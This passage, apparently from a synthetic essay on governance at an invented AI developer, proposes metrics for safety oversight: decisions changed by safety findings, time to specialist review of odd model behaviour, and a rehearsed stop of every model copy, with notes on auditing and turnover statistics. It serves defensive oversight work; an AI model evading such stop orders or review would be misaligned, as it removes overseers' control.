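| Decisions changed | Releases, permissions or training plans that staff altered because of a safety finding | None in a year |
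| Time to specialist review | Time from the first record of odd model behaviour to a specialist's review, including planted cases | More than one working day |
| Rehearsed stop | Time from the order to stop until the last copy stops | More than an hour, or staff look for someone to overrule the order |

The developer should measure all five before it reorganises so that it has something to compare the results with. Internal auditors should collect the figures, because the head of a merged department would be reporting on their own performance.

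If each of the 12 specialists has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, there is about a 56% chance that at least two will leave, even at a well-run company, so two departures are no sign of dilution. It would be much more worrying if two posts stayed empty for six months while the security department filled its own vacancies.

The count of changed decisions is also ambiguous. If safety findings normally alter one release in three, a year with six releases has about a 9% chance of no changes, so a count of zero is suspicious but could be luck. A high count isn't necessarily good either, because it may mean that specialists see each model too late to influence its training. Staff could also inflate the count with trivial edits. An auditor should pick a few of the changes, read the documents and ask what would have happened without the finding.

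The rehearsal should be held at an inconvenient time, such as a weekend when both heads are away, and cover every copy of the model and every version derived from it. OpenAI needed several days to find and shut down all the related models after the Hugging Face attack. If the invented developer's deputies don't know who can give the order, or stop the main model but miss a copy running in another team's test, they can fix the problem before a real incident.
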